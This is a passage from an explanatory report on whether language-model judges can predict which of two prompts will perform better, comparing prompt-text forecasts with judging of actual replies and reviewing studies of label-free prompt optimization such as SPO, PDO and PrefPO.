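The best objection to step 5 is that a weather forecast is also a claim about something nobody has observed yet, and people sensibly carry umbrellas because of it.

Weather forecasts earn their trust through checking. Meteorologists compare past forecasts with the weather that followed, and they compare the forecasters with simple rules such as "the same as yesterday". In a desert, someone who predicts a dry day every day will nearly always be right without any skill. The matching test for a judge of prompts would be whether it beats a rule such as "choose the longer prompt". (Researchers have run some tests of judges' forecasting skill, and a later section covers them.)

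Let h be the share of prompt pairs on which a judge has picked the prompt that turned out better. If the owner starts with no opinion about two new prompts of the same kind, a verdict for A makes the odds that A is better

h : (1 − h)

If the judge has been right 70% of the time, the odds that its verdict is right are 7:3, which is real evidence. If it has been right only 50% of the time, the verdict provides no evidence. Without a record, the owner doesn't know how much evidence the verdict provides, if any.

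A judge's verdict on prompt text may still provide some evidence. It would provide none only if h were exactly 50%, and there is no reason to expect that. *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (2025) found that models given only descriptions of benchmarks could provide useful signals about which would be harder, though they struggled to predict exact scores. But the verdict is not sufficient evidence without a check against outcomes. The check can use past cases, provided they resemble the new one. A judge that picks good maths prompts for one task model may be bad at picking customer service prompts for another.

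A judge with a good record can pick the better prompt more often than a small test does. Suppose again that the task model is right 62% of the time under A and 70% under B, but the owner tries only ten questions with each prompt. If the answers are independent, B scores higher 56% of the time, the prompts tie 17% of the time, and A scores higher 27% of the time. A judge that picks the better prompt in about 70% of such pairs would be more reliable than this test.

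The owner can fix the small test by adding questions. With 2,000 questions, B's eight-point lead would be more than five standard errors from zero, which is far more than enough to outweigh 7:3 odds in favor of A. Adding calls to the judge doesn't strengthen the evidence in this way. A forecast is therefore most useful when tests are expensive, for instance to choose which five of 50 draft prompts to run first.

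### Instruments can err too

A thermometer also measures temperature indirectly, since it shows how far a liquid has expanded and someone has to convert that into degrees. If every measurement relies on an instrument that could be wrong, it may seem arbitrary to count the thermometer's reading as a measurement but not the judge's forecast.

JCGM's *[VIM3] 2.1 measurement*, an entry in the official vocabulary of measurement science, defines measurement as "experimentally obtaining" values that someone can reasonably attribute to a quantity. A comment on the definition allows models and calculations, so using a language model does not rule out calling the result a measurement. But the entry also presupposes a description of the quantity and a calibrated measuring system, and a judge is not calibrated if its owner has never compared its verdicts with outcomes.

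Calibration alone doesn't distinguish a measurement from a forecast, because a weather service can calibrate its forecasts too. *The concept of validity*, by Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, gives a stricter condition for psychological tests. A test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it *cause* variations in the result. A thermometer meets this condition because warmer air makes its liquid expand.

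A hypothetical change to the task model shows how this condition applies to a judge of prompt text. If the company behind the model replaced it with a version that follows prompt A much better, V(A) might rise from 62% to 75%. The judge would still read the same two prompts and return the same verdicts in the same proportions, because the task model's replies don't affect it. If the owner reran the 2,000 questions, the new replies would change the count.

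A judge's forecast is indirectly connected to real performance. Earlier models responded well to some prompts, people wrote about it, and the judge learned from what they wrote. This may be why a judge's forecasts have some value, but the evidence behind them comes from other prompts on other models. Similarly, a long-range weather forecast based on past winters can be quite accurate, but it won't change if this winter turns out to be unusual.

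A measurement in this sense can be inaccurate. A thermometer in direct sunlight may give a worse estimate of the air temperature than yesterday's forecast did. The owner's test can also go wrong if the support desk's answers contain mistakes or the past questions don't resemble next month's. The owner can find these faults by examining the questions, the replies and the answers, but a forecast from prompt text provides no replies to examine.

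### When the judge reads the replies

In response judging, step 2 is false. The judge has real replies, so its verdicts can change when the task model changes, but the scoring remains uncertain.

Let s(x, y) be the judge's score for a reply, alongside the owner's own score u(x, y). For each prompt, let e(p) be the average amount by which s exceeds u. With enough messages, the judge's average scores for A and B will differ by

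V(A) − V(B) + e(A) − e(B)

If the judge overrates both prompts equally, e(A) and e(B) cancel and the comparison is sound. The ranking can be wrong if the judge overrates one prompt's replies more than the other's.

Suppose the judge marks each of the 2,000 answers right or wrong without seeing the support desk's answers. It passes 90% of the correct replies and 20% of the wrong ones, whichever prompt produced them. A's pass rate is then 63.4% and B's is 69.0%, so B's lead shrinks from 8 points to 5.6. Now suppose that A's reassuring tone makes its wrong replies more convincing, and the judge passes half of them. A's pass rate rises to 74.8%, above B's.

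Much as in step 4, asking the judge again about the same replies does little to remove its bias toward reassurance. Running more messages reduces the effect of chance in which questions came up, but not the scoring error, so it only makes the estimate of A's false lead more precise. The owner does now have replies, though, and can estimate e(A) and e(B) by checking some of them against the support desk's answers.

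Response judging produces a proxy score when s and u differ, and something close to a measurement when they are nearly the same. The judge's taste has little effect on the verdict if it is given the support desk's answer and only has to confirm that a reply states the same refund deadline. But when the judge has to decide which of two apologies will keep a customer loyal, its verdict depends on a guess about the customer.

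### Three borderline cases

The owner could tell the judge to write a likely reply under each prompt before choosing. This might improve the forecast by making the judge take actual customers into account. But the replies would also be the judge's predictions, so they would contain any mistakes it makes about how customers respond.

*LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) tested something similar. Models had to make a small change to an input, such as the description of a house, that would change their own answer about it. The researchers told them to imagine seeing the new version in a fresh context and warned them that a separate copy of the same model would check the result. The models followed the steps, but their overall results hardly improved.

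Zeng and colleagues give an example of a plausible but mistaken simulation. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 for a short program to find the largest item in a list, and two of its five attempts used a loop. They then asked it to predict the effect of adding an instruction to introduce three variables named `for_`, `while_` and `range_`. Opus wrote that the names didn't require loops and that "I'd probably still use max()", a built-in function that needs no loop. With the instruction added, all five of its programs used a loop.

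If the judge is also the task model, the owner can observe its real replies under working conditions by giving it only prompt A and a customer's message in a new session. A reply that the model predicts during a comparison is not an observation, because the model has both prompts in view.

When the judge is given one sample reply from each prompt, step 2 is false, but only barely. Suppose prompt A is 62% accurate, prompt B is 70% accurate, and their answers to one shared question are independent. There is a 27% chance that only B's reply is correct and a 19% chance that only A's is. The other 55% of the time, both are right or both are wrong, and the replies give even a perfect judge of correctness no evidence about which prompt is more accurate. Its verdict about the prompts will then mostly reflect its prior. One reply can still reveal a gross failure, such as answering in the wrong language.

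Sometimes the goal of a task is to get high grades from the same judge, as when someone enters a chatbot in a contest that GPT-4 grades. In that case u is the judge's verdict, so response judging measures V(p) directly, and the only uncertainty comes from the sample of questions and replies.

A judge that reads only the prompt is making a forecast, even when the same judge also scores the replies. It has to predict how it would score replies it hasn't seen, and the prompt it rates highest may not produce the replies it rates highest. For example, it might give a high score to a long list of careful instructions, then low scores to the stilted replies they produce.

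*RPRA* (Ashley, Le Lan and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models can predict a judge's grades. Before answering a question, each of eleven models predicted whether the judge, Llama-3.3-70B, would grade its answer "great", "ok" or "bad". Smaller models typically did no better than random guessing, while models that reason before answering often did better. Many of the weaker predictors improved when given a "report card" showing their most common past grade on each type of question, though this seldom helped on scientific programming.

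Llama-3.3-70B was both the judge and one of the eleven models, so it had to predict the grades it would give its own answers. On medical questions, the report card greatly improved its predictions, which means that being the judge was not enough for it to predict its own grading well. When it graded, it had the dataset's correct answers and all eleven models' responses, but it had neither when it made its predictions.

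## Can a model tell which prompt will work better?

Few researchers have checked how often a judge that only reads two prompts picks the better one. The most direct check found for this report, *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models* (Cao, Cai and colleagues, 2024), is already dated. It started from a varied set of user requests. GPT-4 reworded each request in ten ways, and people then corrected the rewordings so that they read naturally and kept the original meaning.

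The seven models tested were ChatGPT (a version of GPT-3.5) and six open models from the Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma families. Each answered all eleven versions of each request. GPT-4 Turbo compared each answer with one of its own and estimated the probability that the tested model's answer was better. A score of 50% means a tie with GPT-4 Turbo.

Wording seemed to matter a great deal. Llama-2-70B-chat scored 29.18% on average, but 9.38% on the worst of the eleven versions of each request and 54.86% on the best. These extremes somewhat exaggerate the effect of wording, because the scores are noisy and the highest and lowest are partly due to luck. Two versions picked at random differed by 16.33 points on average, which is a better estimate of how much the choice between two wordings matters.

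Cao and colleagues then showed four of the models two versions of a request and asked which would get a more helpful, accurate and comprehensive response from them. This is prompt-text judging in which the task model is also the judge. Each pair appeared in both orders, and a choice counted as correct if the chosen version had scored higher for that model.

| Model | Correct on best against worst | Correct over all pairs |
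|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 70B | 58.92% | 53.02% |
| Llama 2, 13B | 50.57% | 49.84% |
| Llama 2, 7B | 49.73% | 50.05% |
| ChatGPT | 51.00% | 50.16% |

Random guessing would score 50%, and only Llama-2-70B did noticeably better. It still chose its worst version of the prompt over its best 41% of the time. Some of the models may not have been comparing the prompts, since a model that always picks the first prompt would also score 50%.

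When the three Llama models rewrote the prompts to their own liking, the results were worse than random choice would suggest. Average scores fell by 10.04 points (7B), 13.15 points (13B) and 13.53 points (70B). However, a rewrite can lose part of the request, and a judge choosing between two finished prompts cannot make that mistake.

Combining all the prompt versions instead of choosing one worked better for some models. Cao and colleagues had each Llama model write a single answer by averaging its word probabilities over all eleven versions. Llama-2-70B scored 31.36% this way, slightly above its average for single versions, but Llama-2-13B dropped from 23.97% to 17.26%. The method takes several times as much computing.

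### A hard test of old models

These models are weak by today's standards, and paraphrases are hard for any judge to rank because they give the same instructions in different words. The shoe shop's two prompts give different instructions, so a judge might detect that one of them never mentions the returns policy.

The scores are also a proxy for real performance, because GPT-4 Turbo assigned them. When two versions scored almost the same, the difference may come from chance variation in the replies or in GPT-4 Turbo's judgments, so even an excellent forecaster would be right only about half the time on such pairs. This helps explain the results over all pairs, but it explains less of the failure on pairs of the best and worst versions.

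So the test shows that these models could barely tell which wording would work better for them. It doesn't settle whether a strong current model could pick the better of two prompts that differ in substance.

### What newer models can forecast

No equivalent test of current models appears to exist. Several newer studies cover related questions, with accuracy ranging from worse than guessing to about 80%.

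In *Benchmarking Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models*, Razavi, Soltangheis and colleagues (2025) used 11,469 factual questions with nine rewordings each. They asked two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral-Nemo, to predict whether they could answer each version correctly, then compared the predictions with the models' actual answers. On questions from TriviaQA, a quiz collection, the predictions were right 47% to 52% of the time. Llama predicted it would answer nearly every version correctly. It did the same on HotpotQA, a harder collection where only about 11% of versions got a correct answer, and its predictions were right 17% of the time.

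Larger models also misjudge themselves. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) found in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* that every model they tested overestimated its chances of succeeding at a task. Most could still tell likely successes from likely failures better than chance. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this, although Claude models did improve. What the model is asked to assess may also matter. Across 12 models and 38 tasks, *Beyond Confidence* (2026) found that a model's reports of effort and ability predicted correct answers better than its stated confidence did.

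Predicting which tasks are hard is a different skill from predicting which prompt will work better, because both prompts face the same task. Zeng and colleagues came closer to testing the second skill when they asked models about edits to a prompt. Some small and mid-sized models were better than several of the strongest ones at predicting whether an edit would change the answer. Claude Opus 4.7 also misjudged how it would write code for an unedited prompt. It gave a 92% chance that its code for one problem would call at least one function from a list of common built-ins, but only one of its five programs did.

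The most encouraging evidence comes from forecasts of machine-learning experiments. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) tested five current models on 269 ideas for changing the code in eight data-science competitions. The models predicted the new score for each idea, and the researchers compared the predictions with real training runs.

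Claude Opus 5.5 correctly predicted whether the score would rise or fall for 82% of the ideas, Claude Fable 5.1 for 78% and GPT-6 Astra for 76%. The weakest model, Kimi K3, was right for 69%. Opus's predictions had an R² of 0.49, meaning they accounted for about half the variation in the real changes. All five models underestimated large changes.

Accuracy on one task said little about accuracy on the next. GPT-6 Astra's R² was 0.81 on one competition and 0.02 on another.

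The forecasters had advantages that a judge of prompts usually lacks. They saw the current code, its score and the exact change. Half of the ideas were also meant to worsen the score, and those may be easier to spot than the weaker of two ideas meant to improve it.

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) gave models pairs of research ideas from published papers and asked which idea in each pair had performed better. GPT-4.1 was right 51.9% of the time, though the scoring was a little strict: a forecast counted as wrong if it changed when the order of the ideas was swapped. After training on 6,000 past pairs, and with a tool for finding related papers, the model reached 77%. On a subset of 45 pairs, this system got 64.4% right, while the majority vote of five human experts got 48.9%.

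*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar improvement for a much smaller model, from 20.13% to 77.1%. In both studies, the improvement came from training on real outcomes.

Wen and colleagues also ran a small test on prompting. Their trained system picked the winner in 21 of 33 unpublished comparisons (63.6%) between a new prompting method and a baseline. Coin tosses would do at least that well about 8% of the time. The test also compared general methods, whereas the shop has to choose between two specific prompts.

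Given these results, a strong current model would probably do better than chance at picking the better of two prompts that differ in substance. Nobody seems to have measured how much better.

### The best prompt depends on the task model

Predicting which prompt will work better is difficult partly because a prompt that works well for one model may not work well for another. Cao and colleagues ranked the eleven versions of each request separately for each model and measured agreement between the rankings with Kendall's W, which is 1 when all rankings are identical and 0 when there is no overall agreement. Across all seven models, the average W was 0.238.

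They found higher values within model families and read these as moderate to strong agreement. But W depends on how many rankings go into it. For k unrelated rankings its expected value is 1/k, so two models that agree only by chance will average 0.5. The average rank correlation between pairs of models is easier to compare across groups, and it follows from W:

r = (kW − 1)/(k − 1)

| Models | W | W expected by chance | Average correlation between two models |
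|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | 0.238 | 0.143 | 0.11 |
| Three Llama 2 models | 0.443 | 0.333 | 0.16 |
| Two Gemma models | 0.548 | 0.500 | 0.10 |
| Llama, Gemma and Mistral, about 7B each | 0.401 | 0.333 | 0.10 |

Agreement between models was slight everywhere, and belonging to the same family made little difference. Noise in the scores would also lower these correlations, so the true agreement may be higher. Even so, the wording that worked for one of these models would have been a poor guide to what worked for another.

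The differences in performance between prompts can look arbitrary. *The language of prompting* (Leidinger, van Rooij and Shutova, 2023) tested 550 prompts that varied in grammar and vocabulary. Some asked a model to classify film reviews with questions such as "May you find this movie review positive?" On one set of reviews, OPT-30B was right 82.3% of the time with "may" and 66.0% with "might". The change made little difference to LLaMA-30B, and on a second set of film reviews OPT-30B did slightly better with "might". A judge model seems unlikely to predict these results from the text of the prompts.

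Later models show similar differences. *Prompt perturbation and fraction facilitation sometimes strengthen Large Language Model scores* (2025) compared 58 scoring prompts on six models, including Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3. For most pairs of models, how well a prompt worked on one was only weakly correlated with how well it worked on the other. DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3 were an exception, with a correlation of 0.52.

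In *What Makes a Good Natural Language Prompt?* (2025), Do, Dinh and colleagues surveyed more than 150 papers and blog posts and listed 21 recommended properties of prompts, such as clarity, politeness and worked examples. They found that the effects of these properties varied by model and task. In their own tests on reasoning problems, improving one property often helped more than improving several at once.

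In *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, Commey (2026) tested two small models on answering questions from supplied documents and citing them properly. Adding a set of generic rules to the user's message cut Qwen 2.5's passes from 26 out of 30 to 9. Firmer instructions about the output format, however, helped both models extract data. A judge that rewards prompts for following general advice could easily prefer the version with the harmful rules.

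Benjamin Wilson, an engineer at the forecasting platform Metaculus, tested whether prompts that work well on one company's models also work well on another's. A program searched for prompts that made GPT-4.1 better at predicting real-world events, and Wilson tried the top two on 230 new questions with five models. Both beat the ordinary prompt on three OpenAI models (GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-nano and o4-mini) but did worse than it on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and on DeepSeek-R1.

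On Wilson's scale, a model that always answers 50% scores 0, and one that matches the Metaculus community's forecasts scores 38.8. GPT-4.1-nano scored −6.35 with the ordinary prompt, and 0.40 and 11.72 with the new ones. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 20.30 to 16.28 and 18.11, but the error bars overlap.

Wilson calls the findings preliminary, and the provider may not fully explain them. DeepSeek-R1 already did well with the ordinary prompt, while GPT-4.1-nano did worse than always answering 50% would, so the latter had far more room to improve. Still, anyone who changes the task model should test the prompts again, especially if the new model comes from a different company.

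Current models may be less sensitive to how a prompt is written. *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (2025) found that models trained to reason before answering gained only marginally from better prompts, while some others gained a lot. If this holds more widely, two sensible prompts for a strong reasoning model will often perform about equally well. It would then be harder to predict which one will work better, but a wrong prediction would matter less. Prompts that give the assistant different facts or rules would still lead to different replies.

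### Predictors that do better than asking

A researcher can also look for properties of a prompt that correlate with good performance, rather than rely on a model's judgment. One such property is *perplexity*, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text. Gonen and colleagues reported that models perform better with prompts of lower perplexity. Cao and colleagues found no such rule. For about 45% of the requests, the correlation between perplexity and performance was weak or absent, and positive and negative correlations were about equally common. Leidinger and colleagues also found that perplexity, prompt length, word frequency and ambiguity did not generally explain performance.

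Cao and colleagues also trained a small neural network to pick the better of two prompts using the *hidden states* of the task model, Llama-2-7B, which are the numbers the model computes as it reads. The network's accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing, even when the prompts were new pairs of versions of requests in its training data.

Simple properties of a prompt may fail to predict performance because their effects are nonlinear or depend on each other. Over 20 models, *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?* (2026) found that more specific prompts raised the average quality score from 3.70 to 3.80, but the most specific prompts lowered it to 3.64. *Predicting LLM Performance from Prompt Linguistic Features* (2026) had more success by combining many features of a prompt's language. On tasks from requirements engineering, the work of specifying what software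 should do, a random forest (a method that averages many decision trees) reached an average R² of 0.405. Simpler methods explained much less of the variation in performance. The forest was trained on measured results from the same kind of task, so its success doesn't mean that a judge model could predict performance without such results.

In *Knowing How to Edit*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a predictor on a larger scale. They made 11,530 prompts for individual questions, ran each one ten times on Llama-3-8B and recorded whether the model answered correctly more than half the time. They then trained a version of the same model to predict that result from the text of the question and prompt. It predicted correctly for 83.7% of the prompts held back from training.

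Before training it, they tested eight measures of prompt quality to see which went with accuracy, and kept four:

- *likelihood*, the probability that the task model gives to the correct answer under the prompt
- *stability*, how similar its answers are when it runs repeatedly
- *mutual information*, how much the prompt narrows the range of answers
- *query entropy*, how much the answers vary when the model gets the question without the prompt

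The researchers dropped clarity, specificity and coherence, which a language model had scored by reading. These had the lowest weights of the eight measures, but they are also the qualities a judge model is likely to mention when it explains why one prompt is better than another. The four measures they kept describe how the task model behaves. The researchers had to run that model to obtain them, whereas the finished predictor only estimates them from text.

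The 83.7% figure is weaker evidence that the predictor can choose between prompts. Query entropy, which reflects question difficulty, had the largest weight in the trained predictor, at 32.7%. A predictor can score well by separating easy questions from hard ones, even if it cannot identify which of two prompts suits a given question.

Using the model to guide edits gives better evidence that it learned something about prompts. On a legal classification task, the edited prompts raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 83% to 90%, although all the training runs came from Llama-3-8B. On medical questions, which were not in the training data, accuracy rose from 51% to 57%. Each task had at most 100 test questions, so gains of this size could partly be luck, but most of the other results also improved. Some lessons about prompts seem to carry over between models.

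Lee, Kang and Yoo (2025), in *Predictive Prompt Analysis*, had more success with a model's internals than Cao and colleagues did, but on a much narrower question. They asked which instruction would most often make Gemma-2-2B include a certain structure in its code, such as an exception handler (code that deals with errors). The candidates ranged from "Write an exception handler" to "Please, with all my heart, include an exception handler."

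The method uses a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into features, many of which match recognizable concepts. It first finds the features that become more active when a text mentions the target structure. It then counts how often those features are active while Gemma processes each instruction together with ten programming problems. It predicts that the instruction with the highest count will produce the structure most often.

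The predictions had an average correlation of 0.918 with the results of running all 427 problems, compared with 0.740 for generating code for ten problems. They took 42 seconds, while the full run took nearly three hours. But each correlation covered at most eight instructions, and a few very different instructions can easily produce a high correlation. The method also needs access to the model's internals, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not give to customers. And it predicts whether the code will contain an exception handler, not whether the code will work.

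This method sits between a forecast and a measurement, because the task model reads the prompt but never writes a reply.

A few real runs can also go further with the help of old records. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Performance of Symbolic and Prompt Programs with Examples*, treat each test of a prompt as a coin toss with an unknown success rate θ. After a passes and b failures, the probability of each possible rate is proportional to

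P(θ) × θ^a × (1 − θ)^b

where P(θ) is how common that rate was before the test. They estimated P(θ) from 700 pieces of ordinary code and 700 prompts. Most of the code was either always right or always wrong, so three passes in a row were strong evidence that it worked. Many prompts were nearly right, and such a prompt can easily pass three times by luck. If the shop's owner considers every success rate equally likely at first, three passes raise the expected rate to only 80%, with a 34% chance that the true rate is above 90%.

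Their method replaces this blank starting point with records of prompts that behaved similarly on similar tasks. With these records, the method predicted success rates better than the same few tests did alone. But to find similar prompts, it also has to run the new prompt on stored tasks, so it saves the owner more work on writing test questions than on running the model. The records also helped less with GPT-5-mini, the stronger of the two task models, whose prompts behaved more like code.

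## Prompt choice when the judge reads the responses

Several programs use response judging to search for better prompts. They run candidate prompts, keep those whose replies the judge prefers, and write new candidates based on the winners. This is called *label-free prompt optimization* because the search uses no known answers. DEEVO, the Elo tournament described earlier, is one example. Researchers often test these programs on questions that have known answers but use the answers only at the end, to see whether the judge's preferences led to more accurate prompts.

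### One prompt at a time

The simplest of these programs is SPO, which Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe in *Self-Supervised Prompt Optimization*. It starts with an ordinary prompt and three sample questions. In each round, a model reads the current prompt and the replies it produced, then writes a revised prompt. The task model answers the three questions with the revised prompt, and a judge compares the new replies with the old ones four times, in random order. The program keeps the winning prompt. A round takes eight model calls, and a search takes ten rounds.

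With GPT-4o-mini as both task model and judge, SPO's prompts averaged 66.9 out of 100 on five sets of questions, which ranged from graduate-level science to navigation puzzles. The questions alone averaged 61.6, and adding a standard instruction to reason step by step raised the average to 63.8. The best of five rival methods that used correct answers during the search averaged 66.6. SPO cost about $0.15 per set of questions, while the rivals cost between $2.71 and $13.14.

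Three questions are very little evidence for choosing a prompt, and SPO never returns to one it has discarded. Using more questions helped only up to a point. Xiang and colleagues suggest that the judge may do worse when it has more text to read at once. They also tested SPO on writing and role-play, but GPT-4o picked the winners there, so we can't tell from those results whether the writing was better or just the kind that judge models like.

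### Duels between many prompts

The Prompt Duel Optimizer (PDO), by Wu and colleagues, keeps a pool of prompts and can return to any of them. For reasoning tasks, it starts with 20 prompts, which a model writes from sample questions and a list of tips. In each round, it picks two prompts and holds 25 duels between them, each on one question. The judge sees the question and the two replies, which are in random order, but not the prompts.

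PDO chooses which pairs of prompts to compare by *Double Thompson Sampling*, a method for finding the best of several options when each trial compares only two. Thirty rounds make 750 duels and twenty prompts form 190 pairs, so an even split would give each pair only about four duels.

The method keeps track of how much it knows about each pair. Let W_ij be the number of duels that prompt i has won against prompt j, and θ_ij the unknown probability that i wins a duel between them. The program describes its uncertainty about θ_ij with a *Beta posterior*, a probability distribution that it updates after every round:

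θ_ij ~ Beta(W_ij + 1, W_ji + 1)

Before the judge has compared two prompts, every value of θ_ij from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After prompt i has won 15 comparisons and lost 10, the distribution has an average of 0.59. A *Thompson sample* is a random draw from this distribution. About 84% of draws for this pair are above one half and so favor prompt i, compared with half of the draws for a pair the judge hasn't seen.

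The program then picks two prompts:

1. For each prompt, it counts the opponents that the prompt might plausibly beat, and keeps the prompts with the highest count. An opponent counts if the observed win rate plus a margin for uncertainty is at least one half. The margin is √(α log t / N_ij), where N_ij is the number of duels between the two prompts so far, t is the round and α sets how cautious the program is. For each prompt still in contention, the program draws a sample against every opponent and picks the prompt that the most draws favor.
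2. It rules out the opponents that this prompt has clearly beaten, meaning those where the win rate minus the margin is above one half. It then draws new samples for the rest and picks the opponent with the highest sampled chance of winning.

Prompts that lose repeatedly soon stop getting duels. A prompt with a short record has a wide distribution, so the value drawn for it is sometimes high, and it gets another duel.

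PDO also adds new prompts by *mutation*, in which a model writes variants of the current leader, the prompt with the highest Copeland score. A variant might add worked examples or change a few words. In one test, PDO replaced the ten weakest prompts with variants of the leader after rounds 10 and 20. This significantly raised accuracy on 8 of 16 tasks compared with keeping the original pool. On Web of Lies, a set of puzzles about who is telling the truth, accuracy rose from 91.9% to 97.9%.

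### Results against known answers

Wu and colleagues tested PDO on 16 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning problems. Llama-3.3-70B wrote the prompts, answered the questions and judged the duels. PDO's chosen prompt was the most accurate on 13 of the 16 tasks, compared with SPO, two standard reasoning instructions and no instruction.

Some of these wins were large. On Tracking-7, where the model follows seven objects through a series of swaps, PDO reached 64.1% and the next-best method reached 54.3%. Others were much smaller than the variation between runs, such as 93.7% against 93.4% on a task about a table of penguins. On two of the three tasks that PDO did not win, its prompt did worse than no instruction. It scored 71.1% compared with 73.9% on a logic task with seven objects, and 68.1% compared with 69.8% on spotting translation errors.

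Wu and colleagues also chose the final prompt from the same pools by accuracy on labelled questions, to see how much the judge's mistakes worsened the choice. Separately, they measured how often the judge picked the correct answer when two prompts gave different answers.

| Task | Llama-3.3-70B picks the right answer | Claude 4.5 Sonnet picks the right answer | Accuracy of the prompt chosen by the Llama judge | Accuracy of the prompt chosen with labels |
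|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking-7 | 89% | 98% | 64.1% | 66.2% |
| Web of Lies | 85% | 99% | 94.2% | 97.9% |
| Geometric | 59% | 87% | 59.8% | 71.2% |

On Geometric, where the task is to name the shape that a list of drawing commands produces, prompts chosen without labels scored 11.4 percentage points lower than prompts chosen with labels. On most other tasks the gap was about two points or less. These included the two tasks where PDO did worse than no instruction. On those two, even the prompts chosen with labels scored slightly lower than no instruction, so the search had apparently found few good prompts for a better judge to choose.

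Another test replaced the judge with an *oracle* that always picked the prompt with the higher true accuracy. With the oracle, PDO found the best of 20 fixed prompts by the fourth round. With the Llama judge, PDO's leading prompt reached second place on Tracking-7 and between second and third on Web of Lies, but stayed between sixth and eighth on Geometric. The oracle is a very high standard because it knows each prompt's overall accuracy. Even a judge that graded every answer correctly would sometimes favor the weaker prompt, because that prompt gets some questions right that the stronger one gets wrong.

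A little algebra shows why 59% is so much worse than 87%. Take only the questions that exactly one of two prompts gets right, and let w be the share of these that the better prompt gets right. If the judge picks the right answer with probability c, whichever prompt gave it, the better prompt wins this share of the duels:

1/2 + (2c − 1)(w − 1/2)

Suppose the prompts are 71% and 60% accurate and their errors are independent. When exactly one answer is right, it comes from the better prompt 62% of the time (w = 0.62). The better prompt then wins about 59% of these duels if the judge picks the right answer 87% of the time (c = 0.87), but only 52% if c is 0.59. Its lead should exceed two standard errors after about 130 such duels with the first judge and about 2,100 with the second. PDO's whole search has only 750 duels, spread over many pairs of prompts, and in many of them both answers are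 right or both are wrong.

When Wu and colleagues used Claude 4.5 Sonnet as the judge on Geometric, PDO found better prompts than SPO at every budget they tried. A strong judge is expensive, but the owner pays for it only during the search and can use a cheaper task model afterwards.

If two replies give the same answer, PDO's judge compares their reasoning instead, which is weaker evidence. In tests on pairs of prompts with known accuracy, the judge usually favored the more accurate prompt when only that prompt's answer was right, but did so less consistently when both answers were right. Wu and colleagues therefore tried giving less weight to verdicts on reasoning, crediting the winner with 0.7 of a win and the loser with 0.3. This often made progress steadier on the tasks where those verdicts were unreliable.

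How a program uses the verdicts also matters. *UPA* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) grows a tree of prompts in which each new prompt is a revision of an earlier one, and a judge compares the two prompts' replies. A prompt can therefore have a high win rate simply because it was revised from a bad one. The prompt with the highest win rate averaged 64.7 on the five sets of questions that Xiang and colleagues had used. When *UPA* instead shortlisted five prompts, compared every pair and fitted Bradley–Terry strengths, the winner averaged 69.3.

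On the same questions, SPO averaged 66.3 and PDO 67.5. Peng and colleagues then gave the prompts from all three searches to GPT-5 without searching again, and the averages were 90.4 for SPO, 90.7 for PDO and 91.4 for UPA. The search method mattered much less for the stronger task model, although searches run on GPT-5 might have produced larger differences.

### Questions without a single right answer

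Wu and colleagues also tested PDO on MS MARCO, a collection of real search queries with human-written answers. The same Llama model guided the search for prompts and gave the final scores, from 1 to 5, so PDO might have picked prompts whose responses Llama scores highly but that aren't better answers. Llama was given the human-written answer for comparison in the final scoring, which reduces this risk but does not remove it.

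Models from other families rescored the same answers, which came from ten PDO prompts and ten SPO prompts. PDO's lead over SPO was 0.18 points with Llama as the judge, and between 0.09 (Claude 4.5 Sonnet) and 0.20 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) with the other models. So the lead was not just due to a preference specific to Llama. However, the rescoring covered only one of the four question types, and judges from different companies can share a preference, such as for longer answers.

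The researchers also had ten graduate students compare PDO's and SPO's answers to 20 questions without knowing which was which. On average, 87% of them preferred the answer that Llama had scored higher. This is encouraging, but 20 questions is a small sample, and it included only questions where Llama had scored the two answers differently. The study also tested Llama only as the final scorer, when it had the human-written answer. Llama didn't have that answer when it judged the duels.

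On MS MARCO, the judge's pairwise choices between replies led to a better prompt than its separate scores in seven of eight comparisons. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested how well a judge chose between two replies to the same request. Pairwise choices achieved 61.2% of the improvement that perfect choices would have made over random ones, compared with 21.1% for separate scores. Coarse scores often tie, and the program then has no basis for choosing.

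### A judge that never sees the prompts

*PrefPO* (Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari, 2026) hides the prompts from the judge so that the judge assesses only the responses. A well-organized prompt therefore can't win on its appearance, as it might if the judge read the prompts.

In tests on nine BIG-Bench Hard tasks, GPT-4o answered 50 questions with each of two prompts. GPT-5, the judge, read both sets of replies, picked the better set and explained what was wrong with the other. It then used this feedback to rewrite the losing prompt, and the new prompt joined the pool. The search ran for 15 rounds, either with or without showing the judge the correct answers.

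| Task | GPT-4o with an ordinary prompt | PrefPO without labels | PrefPO with labels | GPT-5 answering by itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object counting | 74.8% | 97.1% | 97.8% | – |
| Sports understanding | 77.2% | 96.6% | 96.9% | 78.4% |
| Logical deduction | 68.8% | 91.5% | 91.7% | 100.0% |
| Formal fallacies | 87.2% | 92.9% | 91.9% | 98.0% |
| Causal judgment | 72.2% | 76.4% | 76.1% | 70.6% |
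| Translation errors | 68.8% | 74.9% | 73.5% | 82.0% |
| Movie recommendations | 73.2% | 77.4% | 85.9% | 82.4% |
| Geometric shapes | 64.4% | 80.7% | 91.5% | 82.0% |
| Disambiguation | 54.8% | 67.7% | 81.8% | 72.0% |

(The table leaves out GPT-5's score on object counting because a formatting problem made it meaningless.)

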